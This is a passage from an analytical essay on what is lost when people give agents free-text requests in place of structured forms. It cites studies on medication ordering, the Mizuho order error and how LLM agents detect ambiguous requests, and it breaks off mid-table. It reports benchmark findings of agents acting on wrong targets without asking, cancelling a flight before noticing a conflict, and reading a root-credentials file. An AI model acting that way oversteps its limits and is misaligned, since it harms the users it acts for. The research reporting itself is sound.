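A system can also respond to a mistake more gently. The New Mexico materials mention warnings, automatic correction and a response called "Let's talk about it", which is much like an agent asking a question. But people can ignore a warning. *Use of a Computerized Forcing Function Improves Performance in Ordering Restraints* describes a hospital emergency department where doctors had to renew or discontinue orders for restraining patients before the orders expired. At first, they could dismiss the computer's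 reminder without acting on it. Six months later, the hospital changed the system so that it denied them access until they dealt with the order. This forcing function improved performance, according to the paper's title.

The timing of error messages also matters. *Usable error message presentation in the World Wide Web* (Bargas-Avila, Oberholzer et al., 2007) describes two experiments, with 77 and 90 students at the University of Basel, on when web forms should show errors. To guarantee mistakes, the researchers invented rules they didn't announce beforehand, such as writing names in capitals and putting a slash between postcode and city. Each student saw error messages in only one style. The researchers counted repeat errors, meaning entries that were still wrong after the student saw a message.

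| When and where messages appeared | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After submission, in the form, all at once | 2.00 | 3.48 |
| After submission, in the form, one at a time | Not tested | 3.17 |
| After submission, in pop-ups, one at a time | 1.58 | Not tested |
| After submission, in one pop-up | 6.12 | Not tested |
| On leaving the field, in a pop-up | 5.73 | Not tested |
| On leaving the field, in the form | Not tested | 7.25 |

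*Average repeat errors per student*

Immediate error messages did badly in both experiments. Recordings showed that many students ignored them and kept filling in the form. Bargas-Avila and colleagues suggest that people start in a "completion mode", in which they want to finish, and only later enter a "revision mode", in which they are ready to fix mistakes. The single pop-up did badly because students had to remember the whole list of errors after closing it.

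The early messages did little harm, though. Completion times didn't differ significantly in either experiment, and Bargas-Avila and colleagues note that students who overlooked a message dealt with it after trying to submit, when the form blocked them. An agent's question usually comes at a similar point, after the person has sent the whole request, so it has a reasonable chance of getting their attention. But people can get used to dismissing such questions. Lockton, in a catalogue of design patterns, warns that users who see too many "Are you sure?" boxes may learn to always click OK.

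It is less clear that real websites should wait until submission to show errors. Baymard, which tests the usability of online shops, recommends checking each field as the customer fills it in, because unexpected errors at the end contribute to people abandoning their purchases. The Basel experiments couldn't measure this effect, because the students had agreed to take part and were unlikely to leave. Their rules were also deliberately unreasonable. A note to "use capitals" would have prevented many of the errors, and showing people the rule beforehand is usually better than any error message. MMI Basel's *Usability of Web Forms* summarizes a later controlled experiment in which applying a set of design guidelines to forms reduced completion times and the number of attempts people needed to submit them.

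### When hospitals replaced handwritten drug orders

Many hospitals have moved from free text to forms, the opposite of the change that agents bring, and with much more at stake. Their doctors used to write drug orders by hand, much as people now write requests to agents, but now enter them in a structured form on a computer.

Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, compared the same units of a large hospital before and after it introduced computerized order entry. They counted serious medication errors that reached the patient, whether or not they caused harm. These fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days. Errors that could have injured a patient but caused no harm fell by 84%. Preventable injuries fell by only 17%, from 4.69 to 3.88, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

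We can't credit all of this to the form. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (2011), a summary on a patient safety website, the system also checked doses, allergies and drug interactions, and showed doctors relevant laboratory results. The study also had no comparison group that kept the old method, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

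Later evidence on injuries is more encouraging overall. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled 16 studies and found about half as many medication errors with computerized entry as with paper. Preventable injuries also fell by about half in the six studies that counted them. But 13 of the 16 studies were before-and-after comparisons, which have the same weakness.

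We can tell what structured entry itself catches from which errors disappear when it replaces paper. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* (Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues, 2012) reports this for two hospitals in Sydney. Independent pharmacists reviewed the charts from 3,291 admissions on six wards. Three wards replaced paper charts with electronic prescribing, and the other three, all at one hospital, kept paper as controls. The pharmacists separated procedural errors, such as incomplete or unclear orders, from clinical errors, such as the wrong drug or dose.

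Procedural errors fell by about 90% at the first hospital and 94% at the second. On the first hospital's electronic ward, incomplete orders fell from 379 in 175 admissions to 3 in 164, and unclear orders fell from 85 to 2. Procedural errors did not change significantly on the control wards, so it is unlikely that doctors had simply become more careful.

Clinical errors did not fall significantly on any of the three electronic wards, and on one they rose from 0.99 to 1.70 per admission. This was partly because the new systems caused errors, such as a doctor picking the wrong drug from a menu. But serious errors, with clinical and procedural errors combined, fell by 44% on the electronic wards, and procedural errors accounted for about two-thirds of that drop. Missing and unclear information can therefore be dangerous, and catching it is valuable even if a form doesn't prevent bad clinical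 decisions.

Premise 2 holds up well for missing, unclear and out-of-range values, the faults its wording suggests, but it does not extend to a complete order for the wrong drug. Removing the form would not necessarily bring back all the old errors, because an agent, unlike a paper chart, can notice that an order has no dose. The agent would still have many omissions to catch, since doctors on that first Sydney ward wrote about two incomplete orders per admission even though they knew very well what a drug order needs.

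## What forms get wrong

A critic of forms could point out that the electronic systems in the Sydney hospitals also caused new errors. Forms accept false entries, offer options that don't fit, leave out things people need to say, and show warnings that people learn to dismiss. If these faults are common, someone who skips the form loses less than premises 1 and 2 suggest.

### Valid entries that nobody intended

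In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), Koppel, Metlay and colleagues studied the ordering system of a 750-bed teaching hospital in the United States. They interviewed and observed staff, and surveyed 261 junior doctors, 88% of those who regularly used the system. They found 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

Some of these errors involved valid entries. Doctors who didn't know the usual dose of a drug often looked at the doses on the screen and mistook them for medical advice, but the list showed what the pharmacy bought and stored. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 milligrams and the pharmacy stocked 10-milligram units, the screen showed 10, and some doctors ordered 10. In the survey, 73% had used the screen in the previous three months to find a low dose of a drug they rarely prescribed.

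Dates caused a different problem. A patient leaving surgery late in the day might need a drug "tomorrow" at 7 a.m. If the junior doctor entered the order after midnight, "tomorrow" meant a day later than intended, and the patient waited an extra 24 hours. An agent that reads "tomorrow" at half past midnight faces the same problem, so this is hardly a reason to drop the form.

The study covers one hospital, mostly records risks that staff reported rather than injuries, and does not compare the system with paper orders. American Medical News (2005) reported critics' objections that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital no longer used it. Koppel and colleagues themselves thought many of the problems were easy to correct. But old software is not the only reason people choose the wrong item. *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies*, a 2026 review, quotes a pharmacist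 who blames many errors on staff selecting the wrong drug or strength.

### Options that don't fit

A drop-down menu works well if one of its options is right. *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* reports that some systems forced prescribers to choose directions they didn't intend, and the prescribers then expanded on these in a notes box. The notes often didn't match the directions, so pharmacists had to spend time finding out what the prescriber meant.

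In *Effect of EHR User Interface Changes on Internal Prescription Discrepancies* (2014), Turchin, Sawarkar and colleagues measured how often a prescription's notes contradicted its fields in a Massachusetts healthcare network. For example, the fields might specify one capsule three times a day and the notes two tablets three times a day. Their software found contradictions in 18.4% of about 954,000 prescriptions with notes, written between 2004 and 2011. The sample left out common harmless notes such as "take with food", so the rate among all prescriptions was lower. The software made mistakes, but two pharmacy students who checked 1,000 prescriptions by hand found a similar rate of about 20%.

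Turchin and colleagues traced the contradictions to two causes. Sometimes a doctor later changed either the fields or the notes and forgot to update the other. In other cases, the doctor typed the real prescription in the notes, often because the dose varied over the course of treatment, and accepted the default values in the fields, which made up a valid prescription that nobody had chosen.

The network tried several fixes. Adding "as directed" to the frequency menu reduced contradictions by about 195 per monthly sample of roughly 10,000 prescriptions. A pop-up reminder that the notes should not conflict with the fields reduced them by about 145. The study had no control group, but an unrelated change to the form had no effect, which makes it more likely that the fixes themselves helped. "As directed" is an odd fix because it removes the contradiction by removing the information from the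 field.

A contradiction can even be useful. Turchin and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients with contradictory prescriptions for warfarin, a blood thinner, may have had a lower risk of serious bleeding. This may be because pharmacists noticed the conflict and talked to the patient. The explanation and the finding are both tentative, but they fit Dijkstra's point that redundancy helps expose mistakes.

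### Needs that no field covers

Some instructions have no suitable field. Doctors at six American hospitals wrote 667,429 orders as plain text in 2017, according to *Free-text CPOE orders used as workaround for communicating medication information* (Kandaswamy, Grimes and colleagues, 2022). In a sample of 26,524 of these orders, 42% contained medication information, even though the hospitals had a structured form for ordering drugs.

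In one order, the doctor asked for a blood pressure drug, a new reading an hour later, and a second drug only if the pressure was above 175. The structured form had no way to express that condition. Kandaswamy and colleagues suggest that plain-text orders may point to difficulties in communicating urgency, uncertainty and plans.

Koppel and colleagues found similar complaints. In their survey, 92% of the junior doctors said the system was inflexible and made it hard to specify a drug or order one outside the hospital's standard list. Doctors had to enter unlisted drugs in a separate part of the system. In one case, an order for a drug to prevent organ rejection never reached the pharmacy, and staff overlooked it for six days.

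But people also write notes when a suitable field exists. ECRI's *Time to Rethink the Use of Free-Text Notes in E-Prescriptions?* (2016) summarizes a study of 26,341 electronic prescriptions with notes. In 66.1% of them, the note contained information that the national prescribing standard already had a field for. Some doctors' software may not have offered the field, but other doctors may have found it quicker to type a note.

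### The Mizuho share order

On 8 December 2005, a recruitment company called J-Com began trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. A client asked Mizuho Securities, a large Japanese brokerage, to sell one J-Com share for 610,000 yen. The employee who entered the order swapped the numbers and offered 610,000 shares at 1 yen each.

Both fields took whole numbers, so the order was well formed. A limit on its total value would have missed the mistake, because 1 × 610,000 and 610,000 × 1 are equal. Comparing the number of shares in the order with the 14,500 that J-Com had issued would have caught it.

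The trading screen showed a warning, "beyond price limit". The employee dismissed it by pressing Enter twice, according to Sumida's *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade*, a German translation of and commentary on the Tokyo High Court's 2013 judgment. A Mizuho spokesman said the warning "shows up from time to time", so the employee must have ignored it carelessly, The Yomiuri Shimbun reported in *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities* (2005).

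This carelessness is understandable. Suppose the warning appears on 200 good orders for every bad one (the figures are invented). A trader who always presses Enter is right more than 99% of the time, so reading the warning nearly always seems like wasted effort. *Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists' Activities, and the Emergency Department* reports the same problem in hospitals, where repeated alerts tire staff, who then overlook or override them. At Koppel and colleagues' hospital, allergy warnings appeared only after a doctor had ordered the drug, and some doctors came to rely on pharmacists to check for allergies.

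The exchange's price rule made things worse. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *To All Investors And Concerned Parties* (2005) explains that a newly listed share has no daily price limits until it has an opening price. Mizuho's order completed the first trade, at 672,000 yen, and the system then set limits 100,000 yen above and below that. The system could have rejected the order's absurd price, but it instead treated the unsold remainder as an offer at 572,000 yen, a plausible price and the lowest it now allowed.

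Mizuho tried to cancel the order 85 seconds after placing it, but a bug connected with this substitution blocked the cancellation. Within about four more minutes, the exchange had recorded sales of 43,535 shares, three times as many as J-Com had issued. Mizuho cleared the order by buying the remaining shares itself, and lost nearly 40 billion yen. The Japan Times' *FSA gives Mizuho Securities improvement order for error* (2005) reported that the affair also forced the exchange's president to resign.

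The High Court ordered the exchange to pay damages for failing to halt trading in time, but reduced them by 30% for Mizuho's own fault, citing the employee's mistake and the lack of any limit on the number of shares in an order or second check after a warning. Mizuho had argued that the exchange should have had a rule against orders larger than the number of issued shares. In *証券取引所が取引参加者に対して負う責任*, a study of the earlier district court judgment, Senzu (2013) explains that the court left such rules to the exchange's discretion. The Yomiuri Shimbun recalled that a similar error had already happened in 2001, when the brokerage UBS Warburg offered 610,000 shares of another newly listed company at 16 yen instead of 16 shares at 610,000 yen.

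The client's request was correct. Someone made the mistake while entering it into the form's fields, a step that the agent now performs. A sentence like "Sell one share for 610,000 yen" also attaches each number to its unit, so the numbers are harder to swap by accident than in two adjacent boxes.

### What a sentence can carry

Suppose the restaurant's customer writes, "Book a table for four on Friday at seven. My father uses a wheelchair, so not upstairs." The form has no field for the second sentence, so she could fill in every field correctly and still get a table upstairs.

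The restaurant could add a box for "ground floor only", but this would record the exception without the reason, which is more useful. The reason suggests that the agent should also ask about steps at the entrance, an accessible toilet and space at the table. It also suggests when the exception might not apply: a table upstairs may be fine if the building has a lift. An employee who saw only the ticked box would not know to offer that table.

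People include other things in a request that the form would discard.

| What the customer writes | What the form records | What an agent could do with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| "Friday if possible, but seven o'clock matters more" | Friday, 19:00 | Offer Thursday at 19:00 before Friday at 21:30 |
| "Six of us, maybe seven" | 6 or 7 | Ask whether the restaurant can add a chair |
| "Anywhere but the bar, unless that's all you have" | Nothing | Accept the bar as a last resort |

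The sentence about Friday ranks several bookings, which helps when the first choice is gone. The form can only show that the slot is full and let her start again. It also makes her choose between six and seven, so the restaurant can't tell a firm number from a guess.

This information helps only if it reaches someone who can use it. If the agent's booking tool has the same four fields as the form, the agent may understand about the wheelchair but have no field for it. It would then have to phone the restaurant, find another tool or tell the customer that it couldn't pass on her request.

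### When better rules are the answer

Defenders of forms can reply that these cases show that rules can be wrong or too few, and that unchecked requests are no safer. There is considerable hospital evidence for this reply. Kandaswamy and colleagues note that the ordering system could not check plain-text orders for allergies or drug interactions, and that pharmacists typically couldn't see those orders. *Free Text as Part of Electronic Health Record Orders* (Kazi, Handley and colleagues, 2024) examined 329 safety reports from Pennsylvania about free-text instructions attached to orders. The instructions contradicted the order or other information in 18.8% of the reports, and were confusing, incorrect or misused in 17.6%. The error reached the patient in 73.9%. Because the study included only reported safety problems, these figures don't measure how often free text causes problems.

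The wider evidence also supports structured ordering. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* calls the overall reduction in errors "uncontroversial", while accepting that new kinds of error have appeared. The Mizuho order is not a reason to give brokers fewer checks either, because a limit on the number of shares would probably have stopped it.

The reply is weaker when the proposed fix is to add another field. The prescription form that Turchin and colleagues studied already had separate screens for doses that change over time, but doctors seldom used them, probably because they took too long. A restaurant could add fields for wheelchairs, pushchairs, guide dogs and people who can't sit near a speaker, but most customers would have to read past all of them to book an ordinary dinner. More rules can also mean more warnings, and people then pay less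 attention to each one.

Extra rules about allowed doses also wouldn't help the doctor who ordered 10 milligrams because the screen showed it, since that dose may be right for the next patient. Catching the mistake requires knowing the patient and what the doctor was trying to achieve.

A form and an unchecked sentence are also no longer the only choices. Turchin and colleagues suggested that software might one day detect contradictions while a doctor was still writing the prescription. A language model can compare a note with the fields beside it, so an agent can accept the sentence about the wheelchair and still check for a date and a time. This weakens the case for bringing back the form but strengthens the case for recovering its checks. Premise 1 needs qualifying because rules cover only the needs their designers foresaw and chose to record. Premise 2 still holds for the faults those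 rules cover, although the form may introduce others.

These functions are worth recovering:

- Showing people which decisions a task requires, including ones they haven't thought about.
- Noticing a missing value before acting.
- Attaching each number to its meaning.
- Comparing the request with facts outside it, such as how many shares a company has issued.
- Finding contradictions between different parts of a request.
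- Stopping a harmful action until someone has dealt with the problem, and doing this rarely enough that people still read the message.
- Getting each piece of information to whoever has to act on it, with the reason if the person gave one.

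## Ambiguous and incomplete requests, and whether agents notice them

An agent can only deal with a problem in a request if it notices the problem. The examples so far have mostly been ambiguous or incomplete requests, but people also send agents requests that are vague, contradict themselves or rest on a mistake. A form catches some of these problems but not others, so skipping it matters more in some cases than in others.

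### Five kinds of unclear request

| Kind | Example | Problem | What the booking form does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "Book a table for seven on Friday" | Two readings call for different bookings | Prevents it, because each box gives its number a meaning |
| Incomplete | "Book a table for four on Friday" | There is no time | Catches it, because the form requires a time |
| Vague | "Book somewhere cheap" | "Cheap" has no clear limit | Nothing, because the form has no field for price |
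| Contradictory | "Table for four: me, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev" | The message names five people | Nothing, because the form never sees the names |
| Based on a false assumption | "Book a table for 31 June" | June has 30 days | Prevents it, because the calendar has no such date |

A form can catch a contradiction if it has fields for both of the conflicting details. For example, a hotel page rejects a departure date before the arrival date. The restaurant's form has no field for names, so it would record a party of four even though five people are coming. Premise 3 is true of all five requests, since none of them is checked before it reaches the agent. But this form wouldn't have caught the problems in the vague and contradictory requests either, so those requests didn't lose a check by bypassing it.

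Vagueness is easy to confuse with ambiguity. "For seven" is ambiguous because it has two separate readings, which a person can list. "Cheap" is vague because it has no exact limit. Most people would call a £15 dinner cheap and a £90 one expensive, but nobody can name the price at which dinner stops being cheap. Specialists define ambiguity differently. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) describes a common scheme that sorts ambiguity by whether it comes from a word, the grammar, the logic or the context, and a newer scheme that also includes vagueness and incompleteness. Narrower definitions are more useful for an agent because the remedies differ. An ambiguous request needs a choice between readings, while a vague one needs a limit that the person may never have thought about.

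A request based on a false assumption needs a correction. *Clarify Before Executing* (2026), which tests agents that operate 3D tools, treats such mistakes separately from missing values. In one type of test, the user supplies a flat .jpg image for a task that needs a 3D .ply file. An agent can catch this by comparing the request with the tool's rules, much as a form would. Agents have a harder time catching mistakes that no rule covers, such as asking for the table by the piano at a restaurant that sold its piano last year.

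Whether a request is unclear also depends on the situation. *AmbiK* (2025), a set of kitchen tasks that tests how well software detects ambiguity, calls an instruction ambiguous if the objects in the room leave several choices for at least one step of the plan. "Pick up the cup" is clear if the kitchen has one cup but ambiguous if it has three. If the three cups are identical, though, the person probably doesn't care which one she gets.

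### Harmful and harmless ambiguity

Engineers dealt with ambiguity long before agents existed, because most documents describing what new software should do are written in ordinary language. In *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011) studied pronouns such as "it" and "their" in these documents. They collected 200 examples in which a pronoun could refer to more than one thing, and had at least 13 people with computing backgrounds interpret each example.

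Yang and colleagues call an ambiguity innocuous when readers agree on the meaning and nocuous, or harmful, when they don't. An innocuous example is "A prototype exists for this process and it will be examined for reuse." Grammatically, "it" could mean the prototype or the process, but every reader chose the prototype. A nocuous example is "The MANUAL schema models the system behavior when it is in manual override mode." Seven readers thought "it" was the schema, and six thought it was the system behavior.

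Nearly every pronoun in such documents has more than one possible meaning, so a tool that flagged them all would produce mostly false alarms. An agent that asked about every ambiguity would have the same problem. "Book the Italian place by the river that Ana likes" is ambiguous because Ana may like the restaurant or the river. If the river has only one Italian restaurant, both readings lead to the same booking, and it would be pointless to ask which one the customer meant. After a few questions like that, the customer might start dismissing them all, as the Mizuho trader dismissed the warning on his screen.

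A second reading of a request therefore matters only if a sensible person might mean it and it would change what the agent does.

Agreement among readers is weaker evidence for an agent than for an engineer. Many people have to understand a requirements document in the same way, whereas a dinner booking has to match what one customer meant. Even if 12 out of 13 people read her message one way, she may have meant what the thirteenth understood. Yang and colleagues let the acceptable level of disagreement depend on the risk, tolerating less when failure would be more serious. An agent might likewise accept one dissenting reader in thirteen for a dinner booking but not for a large bank transfer.

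### Checking for missing values

The simplest way for an agent to detect a gap is to list the required fields in the schema of the tool it plans to call. It looks for each value in the request, then in earlier messages and its own records, and treats anything it can't find as missing. For "Book a table for four on Friday", the agent finds the party size and date in the message and the phone number in its records, but it can't find the time.

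An agent can also detect missing information by attempting the tool call. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a system that does this and asks the user a specific question if the call fails because information is missing. This is safe for a search, or for a booking that the restaurant's software will reject if details are missing. But it works only if the agent leaves the unknown field empty instead of guessing.

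Checking for missing values also depends on a good schema. If the tool has no field for step-free access, the check won't reveal that the customer needs it. The check also does little about ambiguity. "Seven" can fill either the party size or the time, though the agent would at least notice that the other field was empty. If the customer had written "Book a table for seven at eight", the agent could assign the two numbers either way and find nothing missing.

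### Comparing several interpretations

An agent can't show every message to 13 people, but it can have a model interpret each message several times and compare the results. The four-step method in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the actions that would follow from each interpretation, so two interpretations that lead to the same booking don't count as a disagreement.

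1. The model independently proposes several interpretations of what the user wants.
2. For each interpretation, it estimates how likely each possible next action is to be the right one.
3. The system measures how much the actions differ between interpretations, and how uncertain the action remains within each one.
4. If the interpretations disagree enough, the agent asks the user. If they agree but the action is still uncertain, it looks for the answer in its tools and records. Otherwise it acts.

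The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, which is 0 bits when one action is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. If pₖ is the set of probabilities under interpretation k, and p̄ is the average over all K interpretations, then:

uncertainty within interpretations = (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

disagreement between interpretations = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

Suppose the model interprets "Book a table for seven on Friday" four times, and takes "seven" as the party size twice and as the hour twice. Each interpretation leads to one definite search, either for a table for seven people or for a table at seven o'clock. If the customer instead writes "Move my Friday booking to eight o'clock", all four interpretations agree, but the agent doesn't know which of two restaurants has the booking.

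| Request | H(p̄) | Within interpretations | Between interpretations | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Book a table for seven on Friday" | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Asks the customer |
| "Move my Friday booking to eight o'clock" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | Looks up the booking |

The total uncertainty is the same in both cases, but only the customer can resolve it in the first, and asking her in the second would be annoying. Lookups should be the more common remedy, at least in customer service. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found that 89.1% of the missing information concerned facts such as the state of an order or the company's policy, while only 10.9% concerned what the user wanted. An agent can therefore fill the gaps in many seemingly incomplete requests by checking its records.

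With their full system, an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model completed 28.17% of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, 4.57 percentage points more than with the best earlier method. The system also includes a second model trained to write good questions, so we can't credit the whole gain to better detection.

The same idea works on documents. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports a test on 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. A model translated each requirement into formal logic five times, and a program checked whether the five versions meant the same thing. They differed for 12 of the 64. Two requirements set limits for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200. After the system clarified the wording, all five versions of every requirement agreed. This is an improvement,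 but it doesn't show whether the new wording matches what the engineers meant.

Repeated samples from one model are also less independent than 13 people. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming exercise about two words that didn't specify what the program should return if the second word was empty. A model translated the description into two formal languages many times. Most translations into one language required the answer "true", while most into the other required "false". Someone using only one language would have seen strong agreement and concluded that the exercise was clear. Disagreement between samples is therefore good evidence of ambiguity, but agreement is weaker evidence of clarity, as it was among the coding agents in the Texas rate-limiter exercise.

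### Asking the model whether a request is clear

Asking the model directly uses fewer resources. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models can recognize an ambiguous question, and whether they act on the ambiguity when nobody mentions it. They randomly sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that people had already sorted into clear and ambiguous. In the sample, 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

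They gave the questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognized many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When asked the questions without any mention of ambiguity, the models nearly always answered. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only in up to about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages, although a passage about one version of *Annie* doesn't show which version the person meant.

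Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous without showing it, and suggest that this is because training rewards answers that people rate as helpful. The gap is real, but the recognition figures exaggerate it. A model that labeled every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones, and most of these models also mislabeled many clear questions as ambiguous. Without the Wikipedia passages, some mislabeled more than half of them. GPT-4 had the opposite bias. It classified about 90% of the clear questions correctly, but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

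Failing to ask isn't always a mistake here either. A good reply to "Who played Annie?" might name all three actresses, and the study would count that as a direct answer. An agent has less room to cover every meaning of a request. If asked to book "a table for seven", it can't sensibly book one table for seven people and another for seven o'clock.

The newest models tested, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are also several generations behind the best models of late 2026, so the 5% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The more lasting lesson, which is also premise 4, is that a model may be able to detect a problem and still not look for it unprompted.

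Prompting is a partial remedy. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models that were only prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a model to do better. Zhao and colleagues' one-line instruction worked much better on flight cancellations, but it limited what the agent could do and didn't require the agent to write a useful question.

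### Separating an unclear request from a difficult task

Many agents can report how confident they are, but a single score doesn't show why confidence is low. An agent looking for a shirt might have low confidence because the shop sells thousands of them, or because the customer didn't mention a colour. In the first case it should keep searching, and in the second it may need to ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent give two scores at each step.

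- Request uncertainty is 0 if the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 if it leaves open a detail on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing.
- Action confidence runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely the chosen action is to help complete the task.

The agent scores the request's uncertainty and explains the score before it chooses an action. If the score is 0.5 or more, it must ask for clarification. An agent that receives "Book a table for four on Friday" can therefore be very confident that checking the free slots would help and still record that the time is missing.

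Matsnev tested this on shopping tasks and on simulated household tasks, such as putting a mug on a desk. He removed details, such as a colour or the object to move, from about half the tasks. If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full request and carried on.

| Model | Shopping: questions that were justified | Shopping: gaps caught | Household: questions that were justified | Household: gaps caught |
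|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 11% | 94% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 55% | 70% | 59% | 93% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69% | 83% | 74% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50% | 51% | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25% | 26% | 71% | 73% |

He combined the two percentages for each test into an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of questions that were justified and R is the share of gaps caught. Averaged over the models, the two-score method's F1 was about 0.28 higher than that of a single confidence score. But an agent that asked about every task would have P = 0.5 and R = 1, for an F1 of 0.67. The two-score method averaged 0.46 on shopping tasks, which is worse than always asking, and 0.68 on household tasks, which is about the same. F1 slightly understates the method's performance because it doesn't count clear requests that the agent correctly left alone. GPT-5.1's questions about household tasks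 were nearly always justified, which matters a great deal to the person answering them.

The poor shopping results may also reflect the test's design. Removing "black" from a request for a shirt doesn't necessarily make the request incomplete, since plenty of people don't mind what colour they get. "Put a mug somewhere" is more obviously incomplete.

The extra scoring may lower task success, which averaged 28.6% with the simplest single-score method and 27.0% with the new one. Each method had at most 2,500 runs, so a difference this small could be chance, but Matsnev did find cases where the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on the task. A more serious problem is that GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method on every test, which makes any threshold applied to its confidence scores less reliable.

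### What newer agents notice

None of these studies repeats Su and Cardie's comparison with the latest models, but several tests of newer agents measure how often they ask without being prompted to. Huang and colleagues' 48 computer tasks are the most useful because they separate the kinds of missing information: the goal (what the agent should produce), the context (what it needs to do the work, such as which file to use) and the constraints (limits on what it may do). The models they tested included GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3.

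| What was unclear | Runs in which the agent asked | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 12.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% |
| Constraints, missing | 4.9% | 0.0% |

The agents asked most often when the goal was missing, probably because it is hard to start work without one. They asked least when a constraint was missing, since they could finish the job without it. Without the constraints, they completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, and broke the unstated rules every time. Some of these violations are unavoidable because nobody can follow a rule they have no reason to suspect. But in all three runs of one task, creating a storage bucket, the agent read a file of root credentials. A careful employee might have hesitated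 to open that file, even without a rule against it.

Huang and colleagues also compared each run with runs of the same agent on the full instructions, to estimate which failures the missing information had caused. The agents had asked a question in about 37% of those failures when the goal was missing, and in about 4% when a constraint was missing.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in coding agents given 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how clearly it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could act without anyone's approval.

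The agents asked more often as the target became less clear, which makes sense because an agent that sees three old branches can ask which one the user means. They didn't ask steadily more as the action became vaguer. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in about 30% of runs when the action was clear, 63% at the third of four levels of vagueness and 50% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a very vague instruction leaves the agent with nothing specific to ask about. The agents acted almost as often when the potential damage was high (64.0% of runs) as when it was low (65.5%).

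In runs where the agent acted even though the target was least clear, it acted on the wrong target 75.1% of the time and did the right thing and nothing more only 8.6% of the time. In runs where it acted on a fully specified target, those figures were 9.6% and 67.9%.

The overall rate of asking ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%, depending on the model and the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% under another. Newer models don't always ask more. DeepSeek-v4, the most recent of the three models, asked less often than Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, which are small and no longer new.

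In Liu and colleagues' tests, some agents noticed a contradiction only after they had acted. For example, an agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure might cancel the flight, find that no window seat was available, and only then report the problem, leaving the passenger without a flight. Liu and colleagues also found that an agent's ability to hold back was largely independent of its ability to complete tasks, so a more capable agent won't necessarily be more careful.

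These results support premise 4. They also suggest that agents are better at noticing when they can't continue than when they might be doing the wrong thing. A form with a required field blocks submission when that information is missing, whether or not an agent could have continued without it.

### What people leave out of research questions

Most of these tests use requests that researchers made unclear on purpose, but *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) started with real ones. For two weeks, three junior researchers used a deep research agent, which searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. If a report didn't meet their needs, they rewrote the question and tried again. For 176 of the 203 questions compared, the final version contained information missing from the first.

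The first version lacked limits on the scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of those 176 pairs. It lacked a precise technical term in 37% and a preference about the answer, such as which things to compare, in 33%. Some questions lacked more than one of these. The figures don't show how often requests are incomplete in general, because they come from just three researchers, who shared only questions that had gone badly.

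A search form with boxes for period and place would have prompted the researchers to supply some of the missing scope. It would have helped less with missing terms, because people who are new to a subject often don't know the right term until they have read about it. Some of the researchers may have learned it from the first, disappointing report.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents. They scored every report on how well it answered the original question. The table shows the results for ResearchQA, the largest test, with all three kinds of detail removed.

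| Agent | Score, full question | Score, stripped question | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
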